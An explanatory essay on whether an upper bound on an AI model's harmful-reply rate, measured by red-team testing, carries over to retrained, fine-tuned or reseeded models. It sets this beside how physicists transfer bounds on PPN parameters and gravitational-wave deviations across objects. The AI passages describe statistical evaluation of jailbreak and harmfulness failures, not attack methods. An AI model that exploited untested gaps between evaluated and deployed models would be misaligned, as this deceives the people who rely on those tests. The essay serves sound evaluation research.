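# Can a safety bound measured on one AI model carry over to others? Model-specific results and universal constants

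## What a bound is, and why one model's bound may not hold for another

Developers test AI models for unsafe behaviour before release and usually report the number of harmful replies out of the total attempts. From these counts they can calculate an upper limit on how often the tested model fails. But the developer will soon have a newer version, customers will have trained copies further on their own data, and anyone who repeats the training from scratch will get a network whose contents differ from the original's. Whether the limit holds for any of these models depends on how similar they are to the tested one, which its test results don't show.

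Physicists who test gravity in the solar system all measure the same few universal constants (quantities that have the same value for every object in the domain), so each new result narrows the range of values that earlier results allowed. Trained models may have no such constants, at least for the properties that matter to safety. If they don't, applying a bound measured on one model to another requires an extra argument.

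### How a trained model comes about

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. The network's architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has, how wide they are and how each feeds the next. Training starts from random parameters. A program repeatedly runs batches of data through the network, measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicted the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it normally fixes both the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

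Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset. Changing any of these produces a different instance. A checkpoint, which is a model's state saved during training, has the same architecture and initial parameters as the finished model but has been trained on only part of the data. A fine-tune starts from the parameters of a base model, which has already completed its main training, and is trained further on new data. Under Trott's definition, both are new instances, even though the checkpoint is closely related to the finished model and the fine-tune to the base model.

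Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models and found that models differing only in their pretraining seed fail on noticeably different prompts, and that even reruns from the same seed diverge. The fine-tuning seed can also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the same small Llama model, fine-tuned with the same data and settings, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on that seed.

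*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) treats an architecture and a training procedure as together defining a probability distribution over models, with each seed as one draw from it. The study compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the predictions of models trained with different seeds became more alike. They then diverged sharply and later slowly converged again, except in the smallest models, which finished about as far apart as they had begun. Every model kept getting better at predicting text throughout. So the checkpoint matters as well as the seed, and a developer who tests one finished model has tested only one draw from the distribution.

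### Severe tests and bounds

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2018) argues that a claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have found flaws in the claim, had there been any. If the method had little or no ability to find flaws, agreement between the data and the claim is not evidence for the claim.

In an example from *Error Statistics* (Mayo and Spanos, 2011), George weighs himself on several scales before and after a trip to Paris. None shows a change, though all of them easily register a potato weighing a tenth of a pound. The claim that he gained no more than δ, where δ is an amount the scales easily detect, has passed a severe test, because a larger gain would almost certainly have shown up on at least one of them. The readings do not establish that his weight is exactly the same.

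That claim is a bound, which is an upper limit on how far a quantity departs from a stated value (here, no gain), together with the error rate of the method that produced it. With the same data, a tighter limit passes with lower severity. Mayo and Spanos work through a test of whether a mean is zero, using 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the observed mean is 0.1, too small to count as a departure from zero. The claim that the true mean is at most 0.6 then passes with severity 0.995, and the claim that it is at most 0.43 passes with severity 0.95. The claim that it is at most 0.2 has a severity of only 0.69, so the data support it poorly. Mayo applies the same reasoning to the PPN parameters, ten numbers that describe how a theory of gravity behaves in weak fields.

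### Three thousand prompts without a failure

For an AI model the simplest bound comes from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Fix a way of drawing test prompts, say at random from a large pool, and let p be the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn in this way. The probability of no failure in 3,000 independent prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

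p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the true rate were 0.1% or more, the test would have produced at least one failure with a probability of about 95% or more. It produced none, so the claim "at most 0.1%" passes with severity 0.95. (The shortcut is the "rule of three": after n clean trials the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.) Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same figure from the other side: it takes 2,995 clean prompts to push the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 0.1% failure rate down to 5%. For a rate of 0.01% the requirement is ten times larger. The same 3,000 prompts support looser claims very well and tighter ones badly:

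| Claim about the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 3,000 prompts if the rate sat exactly at the limit |
|---|---|
| at most 0.2% | 99.8% |
| at most 0.1% | 95% |
| at most 0.05% | 78% |
| at most 0.01% | 26% |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the formula, with α/2 in place of α, which would give about 0.12% here. The trials in that paper are repeated replies to one fixed prompt, so the bound covers only that prompt.

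The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Test sets often contain families of near-identical prompts, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. Kaur applies the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1.9 for families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family. Three thousand prompts then count as roughly 1,600 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.19%. The rate also depends on how the testers elicit and score failures, so changing either method changes the rate even for the same model.

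The limit also does not extend to other prompts. The model might fail mostly on a kind of request that users send every day but that the test pool hardly contains. Kaur concludes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless a further assumption links the two.

Two models that show no failures in testing can still have different failure rates. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to write safer code for comparing secret tokens. Two thousand trials on either the base model or the fine-tuned one typically show no failures, so both get the same upper limit on their failure rate, about 0.15%. Their true rates were different, but it took a few hundred thousand trials in all to establish that the fine-tuned model failed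 less often.

### The missing term

Now let A be the tested model and B one that nobody has tested. Suppose A's failure rate is at most e, and the failure rates of A and B differ by at most d. Then

B's failure rate ≤ e + d.

The error rates also add up. If the methods behind e and d are each wrong at most 5% of the time, the sum may be wrong up to 10% of the time. With e at 0.1% and d at 0.02 percentage points, B's limit is 0.12%, close to A's 0.1%. With d at 5 points, B's limit is 5.1%, which depends almost entirely on d and very little on the result from the 3,000 prompts.

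Testing A supplies e but no information about d. B could be an exact copy of A, or it could be a model that complies with every harmful request. Three thousand clean prompts on A are equally probable in either case, so they are not evidence for one over the other. In Mayo's terms, the test had no capability of finding a flaw in a claim about B. A model from the same developer, built to nearly the same recipe, may behave in nearly the same way, but the grounds for thinking so are earlier comparisons between models. Those comparisons are evidence about d, and they have to be good enough for the size of d that the argument needs.

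A bound measured on one model can fail for a closely related one. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish language model whose developers trained it with three seeds on identical data. On one check, with 50 trials per model, the three resulting models failed 3, 9 and 18 times. The 95% upper limit on the best model's failure rate is about 15%, but the worst model failed in 36% of its trials. A tester who had only the best model could have calculated its limit correctly and still badly underestimated the worst model's failure rate.

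One could get d by comparing the two models' outputs directly. The natural measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. A failure is an event, so the two failure probabilities can differ by at most the total variation, a fact that *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) uses in one of its proofs. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured total variation for 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions at which a copy's top choice of token changed tracked the total variation closely, with a median ratio of 1.05. These differences are per token, though, and small ones can add up over a reply of several hundred tokens. Measuring them also requires access to B, and someone with that access can test B directly.

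A limit on d can also come from how B was made. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proves a theorem about a training method that penalises drift in selected internal components. If the final penalty is at most ε, then under the theorem's assumptions the average probability of refusing harmful requests has changed by at most C√ε, where C is a constant that depends on the set-up. This is the right kind of bound because it limits the change without a new test of refusals. However, because of the square root, ε must be very small for the limit to be tight. Even with C equal to 1, guaranteeing that d is at most 0.1 percentage points requires an ε of at most one in a million.

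The remaining option is to test many models and estimate the between-model spread, which is how much the true values differ apart from measurement error. This is usually done with hierarchical statistical models, which give each AI model its own value drawn from a shared distribution. A handful of models is not enough to estimate the spread precisely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one fine-tuning set-up gave a standard deviation between runs of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The spread also depends heavily on which quantity is measured. In the same three runs, the measure of Greek in the models' written reasoning was 1.00 every time, while the share of cases in which the model never produced the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

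### What "universal" can mean

Researchers who call some feature of AI models universal may have quite different things in mind, and not all of them help with d.

In the strictest sense of "universal", a quantity has the same value in every object, as the speed of light does. Then d is zero, or no larger than the precision to which experiments have shown the values to be the same, and A's bound carries over unchanged. No other sense of "universal" is enough to determine d.

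When people who study the inner workings of networks call something universal, they more often mean that the same kind of mechanism turns up in every model. Trott examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses in processing the current one, and looked for heads that concentrate on the token immediately before. Across nine seeds at each of four model sizes, such heads emerged at about the same stage of training, but their layer varied a good deal and their peak strength rose with model size. A mechanism that produces refusals could likewise appear in every model but differ in strength. Finding it in both A and B would not show how strongly it acts in B or how often something else overrides it, so d would still be unknown.

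"Universal" can also describe a law in which the values differ from model to model but one formula relates them to size or to the amount of data. Such a law supplies d if we also know how far actual models lie from its predictions. Suppose the formula f predicts a model's failure rate, and actual rates lie within r of the prediction. Then the rates for A and B differ by at most d = |f(B) − f(A)| + 2r. The formula gives the first term, but r has to be measured on many models and for the failure in question. If a law was fitted to average prediction error, the fit shows how far models lie from the law on that error, but not on the rate of rare harmful replies.

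A claim of universality therefore raises the same questions whether it concerns gravity or neural networks. What stayed the same across the objects, what varied, and by how much? Would a number measured on one object hold for the next, and if so, at what strength and with what error rate?

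## One set of constants: tests of gravity in the solar system

Most of the many rivals to Einstein's general relativity share its central idea that matter curves space and time and that falling bodies follow the curvature. Physicists call these metric theories, after the metric, the set of functions that gives distances and time intervals in a curved space-time. The theories differ in how much curvature they predict for a given amount of matter. In the solar system, where gravity is weak and the planets move slowly compared with light, they differ only in the values of ten numbers.

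### Ten numbers that describe a theory

The ten numbers are the parameters of the parametrized post-Newtonian (PPN) framework. Will (2014), in *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment*, explains how it works. The Newtonian potential U measures the strength of gravity at a point, and in suitable units it stays below 1 in 100,000 throughout the solar system. In nearly every metric theory the weak-field metric is a sum of the same terms, built from U and a few similar potentials. Only the coefficients in front of the terms differ. The framework puts a letter in place of each coefficient, and each theory supplies its own values. With only the two most important letters, the parts of the metric that govern time and space are

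time: −1 + 2U − 2βU²

space: 1 + 2γU

Gamma (γ) measures how much space curvature a unit of mass produces. Beta (β) measures nonlinearity. Because of the U² term, the combined effect of two masses differs slightly from the sum of their separate effects. In general relativity both parameters equal 1, and the other eight are zero. Those eight describe effects that general relativity excludes, such as local gravity changing with the laboratory's velocity through the universe, or momentum not being conserved.

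The bending of light gives a direct measurement of γ. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by ½(1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds. The part that comes from the 1 is the same in all metric theories, but the rest depends on γ, so a theory with γ = 0 predicts half of Einstein's deflection.

| Theory | γ | β | Other eight parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 1 | 1 | all zero |
| Brans–Dicke | (1 + ω)/(2 + ω) | 1 | all zero |
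| Einstein–aether | 1 | 1 | two can differ from zero |

General relativity gives one set of ten values. Brans–Dicke theory adds a scalar field, a single number at each place and time that helps set the strength of gravity. Its ten values depend on an adjustable constant, ω, and approach those of general relativity as ω grows. Einstein–aether theory, which adds a field with a direction, has the same γ and β as general relativity, so experimenters can distinguish the two only by measuring other parameters.

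### Testing rivals that nobody has developed

Mayo uses this framework as her main example of how severe tests, which would very probably have exposed a flaw if there were one, can build on one another. In her account, experimental work on gravity revived around 1960, and over the next twenty years theorists produced a "zoo" of rivals to general relativity, all of which they could adjust to fit the existing results. Comparing general relativity with each rival was not practical, and many possible rivals had not been worked out.

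The PPN framework let physicists ask how far gamma can be from 1. (Mayo's 2018 book writes this parameter as lambda.) An upper limit on that difference counts against every theory whose gamma differs from 1 by more than the limit, so physicists could test 10, 20 or 50 rivals to general relativity without developing any of them. They set up many of these rivals as straw men, to avoid accepting general relativity too early.

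Earlier results served as premises for later ones. Experimenters had compared the accelerations of small bodies made of different materials and found no difference, to high precision. From this they inferred that gravity must be a metric phenomenon, which the PPN framework assumes. But nobody had checked whether bodies as large as planets also fall at the same rate.

In the 1960s Kenneth Nordtvedt discovered that in Brans–Dicke theory large bodies do not all fall alike. The gravity that holds a large body together has negative energy, which reduces the body's mass by about 4.6 parts in 10 billion for the Earth and 0.2 parts in 10 billion for the Moon. If gravity acts differently on this energy than on the rest of the mass, the Earth and the Moon accelerate towards the Sun at slightly different rates. According to Mayo, Nordtvedt met Robert Dicke, who had co-developed the theory, on a plane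 in 1968 and told him that it violated the equivalence principle, the rule that all bodies fall alike. Dicke then helped to design the test.

The parameter η (eta) measures the size of this Nordtvedt effect and is zero in general relativity. Mayo describes it as a new parameter added to the framework. In the current version it is a combination of the existing ten, and when all of them except γ and β are zero,

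η = 4β − γ − 3.

A non-zero η would shift the Moon's orbit along the line to the Sun, and the Earth–Moon distance would rise and fall by 13.1 × η metres over each cycle of the Moon's phases. Since 1969 observatories have measured this distance by timing laser pulses that bounce off reflectors on the Moon. In Brans–Dicke theory with ω = 10, η is 1/12, so the distance would swing by 1.1 metres either way. Ke, Luo and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Testing the equivalence principle with lunar laser ranging residuals*. About 3,500 measurements made at the McDonald station between 1970 and 1985 scatter around the predicted distances by some 19 centimetres, so a swing of 1.1 metres would have stood out, and there was none.

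The Earth and the Moon contain different proportions of iron and silicates, so if composition affected the rate of fall, it could cancel a real Nordtvedt effect and leave a null result in the lunar test. Physicists at the University of Washington compared how small laboratory bodies with the compositions of the Earth and the Moon fall, and found no difference down to 1.4 parts in 10 trillion. Will combines this with a lunar limit of the same size to get a limit of about 2 parts in 10 trillion on the Nordtvedt effect alone. This is piecemeal testing in Mayo's sense, in which one experiment closes a gap that another leaves open. The combined limit holds only if iron in a laboratory falls in the same way as iron in the Earth.

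### From Cassini's signal to a limit on Brans–Dicke theory

The best direct measurement of gamma comes from the Cassini spacecraft. A radio signal that passes near the Sun arrives late, by an amount proportional to 1 + γ. In 2002, while Cassini was on its way to Saturn, its signals to and from Earth passed within 1.6 solar radii of the Sun. The link used two radio frequencies, which allowed the experimenters to remove most of the disturbance from the Sun's outer atmosphere. Their result was

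γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵.

A measurement of γ can limit the parameter ω in Brans–Dicke theory without an experiment designed for that theory, because γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω) and so 1 − γ = 1/(2 + ω). If 1 − γ is at most 2.3 in 100,000, then 2 + ω is at least 1/0.000023, or about 43,500. Will rounds this to ω > 40,000. The measured value of 1 − γ was −2.1 in 100,000, which is 1.9 standard errors below the limit, so with normally distributed errors the claim that 1 − γ is within the limit passes with a severity of about 0.97.

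The Cassini value dates from 2003 and is still standard. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) quotes it and reports that the BepiColombo mission to Mercury aims to measure gamma to a few parts in a million.

Mariani, Minazzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian test of Brans-Dicke theories with planetary ephemerides*, reached a similar limit in a different way. An ephemeris is a calculation of the planets' positions, fitted to observations. The team rebuilt one within Brans–Dicke theory and found 1 − γ below 2.83 in 100,000 at 99.7% confidence, or ω above 35,382. When they left out the Nordtvedt effect, the limit on 1 − γ tightened to 2.50 in 100,000, but that calculation was inconsistent because Brans–Dicke theory predicts the effect.

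### From the Moon to beta

Ke and colleagues' analysis is also the newest lunar test. It draws on about 35,000 laser measurements up to 2024. They compared the measured distances with the predictions of three independently built ephemerides and searched the differences for the pattern that a non-zero η would cause. With one ephemeris, called INPOP21, they first found a swing of −2.3 millimetres, more than seven times its formal error. On its own this would have meant an η of about −1.8 in 10,000. But INPOP21 leaves out the pressure of sunlight on the Earth and the Moon, and the reflectors expand as they heat up. Together these account for about 3 millimetres. After the corrections all three ephemerides gave results consistent with zero. The best was

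η = (−0.20 ± 0.72) × 10⁻⁴,

where the uncertainty includes three times the formal error, to allow for faults in the modelling.

The team also checked whether their method would have found a violation. They added artificial swings of 1 to 5 millimetres to the data and recovered about 74% of each, then scaled up their real estimate to compensate. However, the builders of the ephemerides assumed that η is zero, so their fits may already have absorbed part of a real signal, which this check cannot detect. Fits that estimate η together with the orbits avoid this problem and give similar answers. The most precise one that Ke and colleagues list, by Biskupek and colleagues, has an uncertainty of 0.54 in 10,000. *Lunar laser ranging analyses of NGLR-1 data with PEP* (2026) uses a newly placed reflector and works towards a precision of one millimetre.

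The lunar data alone do not bound beta. A theory with γ = 1.04 and β = 1.01 has η = 0, just as general relativity does. But with gamma known from Cassini, the formula for η gives

β − 1 = [η + (γ − 1)]/4.

The new lunar value and the Cassini value together give β − 1 = (0.0 ± 1.9) × 10⁻⁵. Will's limit, based on older lunar data, was 23 × 10⁻⁵. The new figure assumes that a body's composition has no effect on how fast it falls. But the laboratory limit that Will cites would allow a composition effect equivalent to an η of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is larger than Ke and colleagues' uncertainty.

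The calculation also assumes that the same gamma applies to Cassini's radio signals and to the motion of the Moon. Suppose the Moon's gamma is larger than Cassini's by an amount Δ. Then

β − 1 = [η + (γ − 1) + Δ]/4,

where γ is still the Cassini value. If Δ could be as large as 0.04, β could be off by 0.01, about 500 times the stated uncertainty. Both measurements could be perfectly correct and the bound on beta would still fail. Δ plays the same part here as d, the difference in failure rates between a tested AI model and an untested one.

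Physicists have some direct evidence that Δ is small. Networks of radio telescopes have measured the bending of radio waves over almost the whole sky, and an analysis of data through 2008 gave γ − 1 = (−1.6 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁴. At two standard errors, this value of gamma could differ from Cassini's by up to about 5 in 10,000. A Δ of that size would move beta by 1.2 in 10,000, about six times its stated uncertainty. The tight bound on beta therefore depends on the theoretical assumption that gamma is a constant, which the agreement between experiments supports only to a lower precision.

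### Theories in which the constants vary

In some theories of gravity, such as the quadratic gravity examined in *Parameterized Post-Newtonian Analysis of Quadratic Gravity and Solar System Constraints* (2026), γ and β change with distance from the source. Each experiment therefore limits their values only at its own typical distance. The orbit of Mercury limits one combination of γ and β to 3 in 1,000, and lunar ranging limits another more tightly, to about 5 in 10,000. The Mercury result still excludes more versions of this theory, because Mercury is closer to the Sun.

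A bound can also fail to carry over from one theory to another because of how astronomers obtained it. *Post-Newtonian Constraints on Scalar-Tensor Gravity* (2026) also considers a theory in which γ and β vary with distance, but declines to apply the existing bound on β to it because astronomers derived that bound with an ephemeris based on general relativity. They would first have to refit the data from the MESSENGER spacecraft, which orbited Mercury, within the new theory. Fienga and Minazzoli (2023), in *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides*, give the same warning about any test that uses numbers from an ephemeris built on one theory to judge another.

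Ten parameters may not be enough either. *A Post-Newtonian Analysis of Regularized 4D-EGB Theory* (2024) describes a theory that needs an additional one. The extra term changes how fast an orbit rotates but not the Nordtvedt effect. Someone using only the standard ten would mistake the term for a change in beta when studying Mercury's orbit, and would then get a different value of beta from data on the Moon.

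In other theories the effective values depend on the body. Brans–Dicke theory has a single ω for all bodies, but in more general scalar-tensor theories ω depends on the local value of the scalar field. Inside a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a dead star, the field can be very different from its value near the Sun. The binding energy of a neutron star is about a tenth of its mass, roughly 200 million times the fraction for the Earth. Such a theory can agree with general relativity on every solar-system test and still predict large differences for neutron stars.

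For this reason physicists separately test pulsars, which are spinning neutron stars whose regular radio pulses serve as clocks. Will reports a study by Stairs and colleagues of 21 pulsars that orbit with white dwarfs, which are much less compact stars. The study limited the effect of binding energy on a neutron star's acceleration to 5.6 in 1,000. Dividing this figure by the binding energy's share of the star's mass gives a limit on η of about 0.06. This is hundreds of times weaker than the lunar limit, but it applies to neutron stars, where the lunar limit may not hold.

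Whether a pulsar bound carries over to the Sun depends on the theory of gravity. Voisin and colleagues, cited by Mariani and colleagues, analysed a pulsar in a triple-star system and found ω > 130,000 in Brans–Dicke theory. Because ω is the same everywhere in that theory, the result also limits 1 − γ in the solar system to 0.76 in 100,000, about a third of the Cassini figure. In a more general theory, the same observations would mainly limit the values for the neutron star itself. Even within Brans–Dicke theory, the limit on ω changes by tens of percent depending on assumptions about how neutron-star matter behaves under pressure.

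Will relies on constancy in his own table of limits. Two of its tightest entries, for the parameters α₂ and ξ, come from solitary pulsars. He notes that these are strictly limits on the parameters' strong-field counterparts, but he lists them as limits on the ordinary parameters.

The evidence that gamma is constant is much weaker for galaxies. *Joint Model-independent Constraints on the Post-Newtonian Parameter and Cosmic Curvature* (2026) combines the bending of light by galaxies with other astronomical data and finds that gamma is 1.119 ± 0.072. This is 1.7 standard errors above the value in general relativity, so it is not good evidence of a departure. But within two standard errors, gamma could be up to 0.26 higher for galaxies than in the solar system, which is about 10,000 times the uncertainty of the Cassini result.

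Mayo calls the lunar result provisional, because gravity in unexplored domains could involve interactions that violate the equivalence principle for massive bodies. In her view, the result extended the domain in which general relativity gives a satisfactory account but did not make the theory more probable everywhere.

### Can any test of a whole theory be severe?

The philosopher John T. Roberts argues in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* that no test of a high-level theory, one whose laws cover all bodies at all places and times, can be severe in Mayo's sense. Such a test would have to be able to expose every way in which the theory could be false. If all tests so far took place in one region of space and time, one can always invent a second theory with an additional field that is negligible in that region and strong elsewhere. The tests would have come out the same if this second theory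 were true, so they could not have revealed that the first was false. Roberts adds that the problem also arises in practice, since Newton's theory passed many tests that general relativity would have passed equally well.

Mayo replies that physicists test such theories by asking separate questions, not as wholes. They ask, for example, how far gamma can be from 1 near the Sun, and each answer can pass a severe test. She argues that even if someone in 1960 had known that general relativity was true, physicists still would not have understood how gravity behaves, or how to use one well-tested part of the theory to investigate another area.

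Roberts accepts that such piecemeal results are valuable but argues that they also depend on untested assumptions. He lists six claims that one might test with the photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse, from general relativity itself down to a statement about the apparent positions of particular stars. Only the statement about the stars is free of sweeping assumptions. Even the claim that the Sun bent the light on that day assumes that no unknown object along the light's path acted as a lens. The PPN parameters have the same difficulty, because measuring gamma makes sense only if some metric theory is true, which is a claim about all bodies everywhere.

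Mayo's reply to Roberts works for bounds applied within the tested domain, but not for bounds applied outside it, where Roberts's additional field could be strong. Applying a bound there requires a separate reason to think that gamma stays the same.

Roberts proposes to call a test severe only relative to stated background assumptions. He asks that these assumptions make some quantity measurable in several independent ways that could disagree, so that people can't choose whatever assumptions suit them. Beta meets this condition because it can be measured from the orbits of both Mercury and the Moon. Will uses Cassini's gamma and reports β − 1 = (−4.1 ± 7.8) × 10⁻⁵ from Mercury's orbit, which agrees with the value from the Moon. If the gamma that governs both orbits differed from Cassini's by Δ, the estimate from Mercury would be wrong by 2Δ and the one from the Moon by only Δ/4, so a large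 enough Δ would have made them disagree. Roberts calls such a check risky rather than severe, because in general nobody can calculate how often it would miss a false assumption.

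## A separate value for every event: tests of gravity with black-hole mergers

Two black holes that orbit each other lose energy by emitting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. As they lose energy, the black holes spiral inwards and merge into a larger one. Since 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States, later joined by Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, have recorded waves from well over a hundred such mergers. Physicists can use each signal to test general relativity in gravity far stronger than any in the solar system.

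The PPN parameters describe weak fields and slow bodies, so physicists need other numbers for black-hole mergers. As the black holes spiral inwards, the phase of the gravitational wave (how far it has progressed through its cycles) follows a series in powers of v/c, the orbital speed divided by the speed of light. In general relativity, the masses and spins of the black holes determine every coefficient in the series. In a common test, physicists change one coefficient from ψ to (1 + δ)ψ and find which values of δ fit the signal. If general relativity is right, δ is zero for every pair of black holes.

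If general relativity is wrong, δ may differ from one pair of black holes to another, because it represents an unknown theory's effect on the wave, and that effect may depend on the masses and spins. A limit on δ from one merger may then not hold for the next, so physicists have had to work out what they can conclude from a collection of such limits.

### Why the results cannot simply be multiplied

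*On combining information from multiple gravitational wave sources* (Zimmerman, Haster and Chatziioannou, 2019) examines the two usual ways of combining events. One is to multiply their likelihoods. An event's likelihood is the probability of its data for each possible value of δ, and the product over many events is much narrower than any single event's likelihood. With N equally precise measurements, the uncertainty shrinks by a factor of √N. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct if δ has the same value in every event.

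The other way is to compute a Bayes factor for each event, which compares how well general relativity and a theory with a free δ predict the data, and then multiply the Bayes factors. This is correct if every event has its own δ, unrelated to the rest. *Towards a generic test of the strong field dynamics of general relativity* (2011) was an early proposal to combine Bayes factors while letting the deviations vary from source to source.

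Each method can miss a real failure of general relativity. In one simulation by Zimmerman and colleagues, the true δ varied at random between −1 and 1, with a measurement error of 1. Multiplying the likelihoods gave growing support for general relativity as events accumulated, because the positive and negative deviations cancelled. In another simulation, δ was 0.1 in every event, which was too small to detect in any single one. Multiplying the Bayes factors penalised the rival theory for adding a new constant with each event, so the combined result again favoured general relativity.

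Deviations can differ between events even when the theory adds only one new constant. Zimmerman and colleagues simulated 18 mergers in a theory where the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, has a small mass. Waves of different frequencies then travel at slightly different speeds, which distorts the signal by an amount that depends on the merger's distance and the black holes' masses. The 18 values of δ differed too much for one value to fit them all. But the theory has a formula linking δ to the graviton's Compton wavelength, a length that is the same for every merger. Converting each δ with this formula allowed the team to multiply the likelihoods and recover the wavelength to about 1%.

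This is the best outcome for carrying a bound over, because the varying numbers depend on a constant. But it requires the right formula, and without one the analyst has to describe how the values vary.

### Estimating a mean and a spread

Isi, Chatziioannou and Farr (2019), in *Hierarchical test of general relativity with gravitational waves*, proposed a method that works without knowing the correct theory. It uses a hierarchical model in which the objects are mergers. They assumed that the true deviations of all the mergers follow one Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimated μ and σ from the data.

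The calculation begins with the separate measurements. Suppose event j gives a deviation of m_j with a measurement error of s_j. The true deviation varies around μ with spread σ, and the measurement varies around the true deviation with spread s_j. The measured value therefore follows a Gaussian with

mean μ and variance σ² + s_j².

This gives the probability of each measurement for any proposed μ and σ. Multiplying these probabilities over all events measures how well that pair of values fits all the data. Bayes' theorem then turns the result into a probability distribution for μ and σ. Real likelihoods are not exactly Gaussian, so the team did this step numerically. If general relativity is right, μ and σ should both be consistent with zero.

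For example, four invented measurements of +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3, each with an error of 0.1, have a mean of zero, which agrees with general relativity. But their variance is 0.09, and measurement error accounts for only 0.01 of it, so the deviations are real. The remaining 0.08 gives a best estimate for σ of about 0.28.

The value of σ also determines how much one event reveals about another. For given μ and σ, the best estimate of an event's own deviation is

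(σ²m_j + s_j²μ) / (σ² + s_j²).

Suppose an event has a measured deviation of 0.4 with an error of 0.2, and μ is zero. If σ is 0.1, the estimate for that event is 0.08, because the other events pull it most of the way to the mean. If σ is 1, the estimate is 0.38, and the other events have little effect on it.

At σ = 0 every event has the same deviation, μ, as with a universal constant, and the method reduces to multiplying the likelihoods. As σ goes to infinity, measuring one event gives no information about the next, and the results are equivalent to multiplying the Bayes factors. Isi and colleagues describe this limit as a theory in which each system has "its own fundamental constant". Between these limits, the method uses data from the events to estimate how similar their deviations are.

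Isi and colleagues tested the method on an invented theory that changes one coefficient, δ₂, by 0.1 in every merger. Detectors cannot fully separate the coefficients, so the change also affects the measured value of another, δ₀. For illustration, the team set the measured δ₀ to 1.1 − 2q, where q is the ratio of the lighter black hole's mass to the heavier one's. They drew q uniformly between 0.1 and 1, so δ₀ ranged from +0.9 to −0.9 and averaged zero.

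With 100 simulated events, the mean of δ₀ agreed with general relativity, but the analysis excluded a spread of zero at more than 99.99%. Someone who looked only at the mean would have missed the failure. The mean of δ₂, the coefficient that the theory changed, excluded general relativity at only 96%. The method worked even though the true values of δ₀ had a flat distribution, not a Gaussian one.

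Estimating σ loses little precision. In simulations where general relativity was right, the limits on both μ and σ shrank in proportion to 1/√N, about as fast as limits obtained by multiplying likelihoods. The method found no deviation from general relativity in the ten black-hole mergers then known, and the best-measured coefficient agreed with the theory to about 1%.

### The catalogue of July 2026

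*GWTC-5.0* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2026) uses this method for several of its newest tests. Its cumulative catalogue for testing general relativity holds 168 events, up from 91 in *GWTC-4.0* (2026). At least two detectors recorded each event, and noise alone would produce an equally convincing signal less than once in a thousand years. Individual tests use fewer events because many signals are too weak or too short.

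The limits on the inspiral coefficients tightened by factors of 1.2 to 2.6. All the estimated means and spreads agree with general relativity at the 90% level. The combined limits on a deviation range from about 0.0004 to about 0.9, and the few events with the strongest signals largely determine them.

One combined result fits less well. After a merger, the new black hole vibrates briefly and settles down, a stage called the ringdown. General relativity predicts the frequency of the main vibration and its damping time, which measures how long it takes to fade, from the black hole's mass and spin. The collaborations measured fractional deviations from both predictions in 31 events. The frequency agreed, but the damping time came out somewhat too long. When they assumed one shared value for all events, they obtained:

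| Events combined | Deviation in damping time (90% interval) | Quantile of general relativity |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.02 to +0.13 | 98.1% |
| All except GW250114 | +0.04 to +0.20 | 99.0% |
| The five with the strongest signals | −0.06 to +0.10 | 69.6% |

The quantile is the share of probability on values more probable than the prediction of general relativity. 0% means full agreement and 100% means full disagreement, so at 98.1% the prediction lies in the tails of the distribution. Adding just one merger, GW250114, the strongest signal in the catalogue, brings the combined result noticeably closer to general relativity.

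The hierarchical analysis gives a mean deviation in damping time between 0.03 and 0.16, with a quantile of 98.7%. This mean deviates the most of the four estimated means and spreads. All four together give a quantile of 92.5%, which is less striking but still higher than the 85.1% in the previous catalogue.

Disagreement of this size can arise by chance. *Catalog variance of testing general relativity with gravitational-wave data* (Pacilio, Gerosa and Bhagwat, 2023) simulated 1,000 catalogues of 10,000 events each in a universe where general relativity is true, and some of the catalogues still appeared to exclude it. Larger catalogues do not remove the problem, because the random error in the mean and its estimated uncertainty shrink together. In these simulations, fewer than 7.5% of catalogues gave a quantile above 92.5%, so the ringdown result would be a mild coincidence if it were the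 only test, but the collaborations ran seven tests, several with many parameters.

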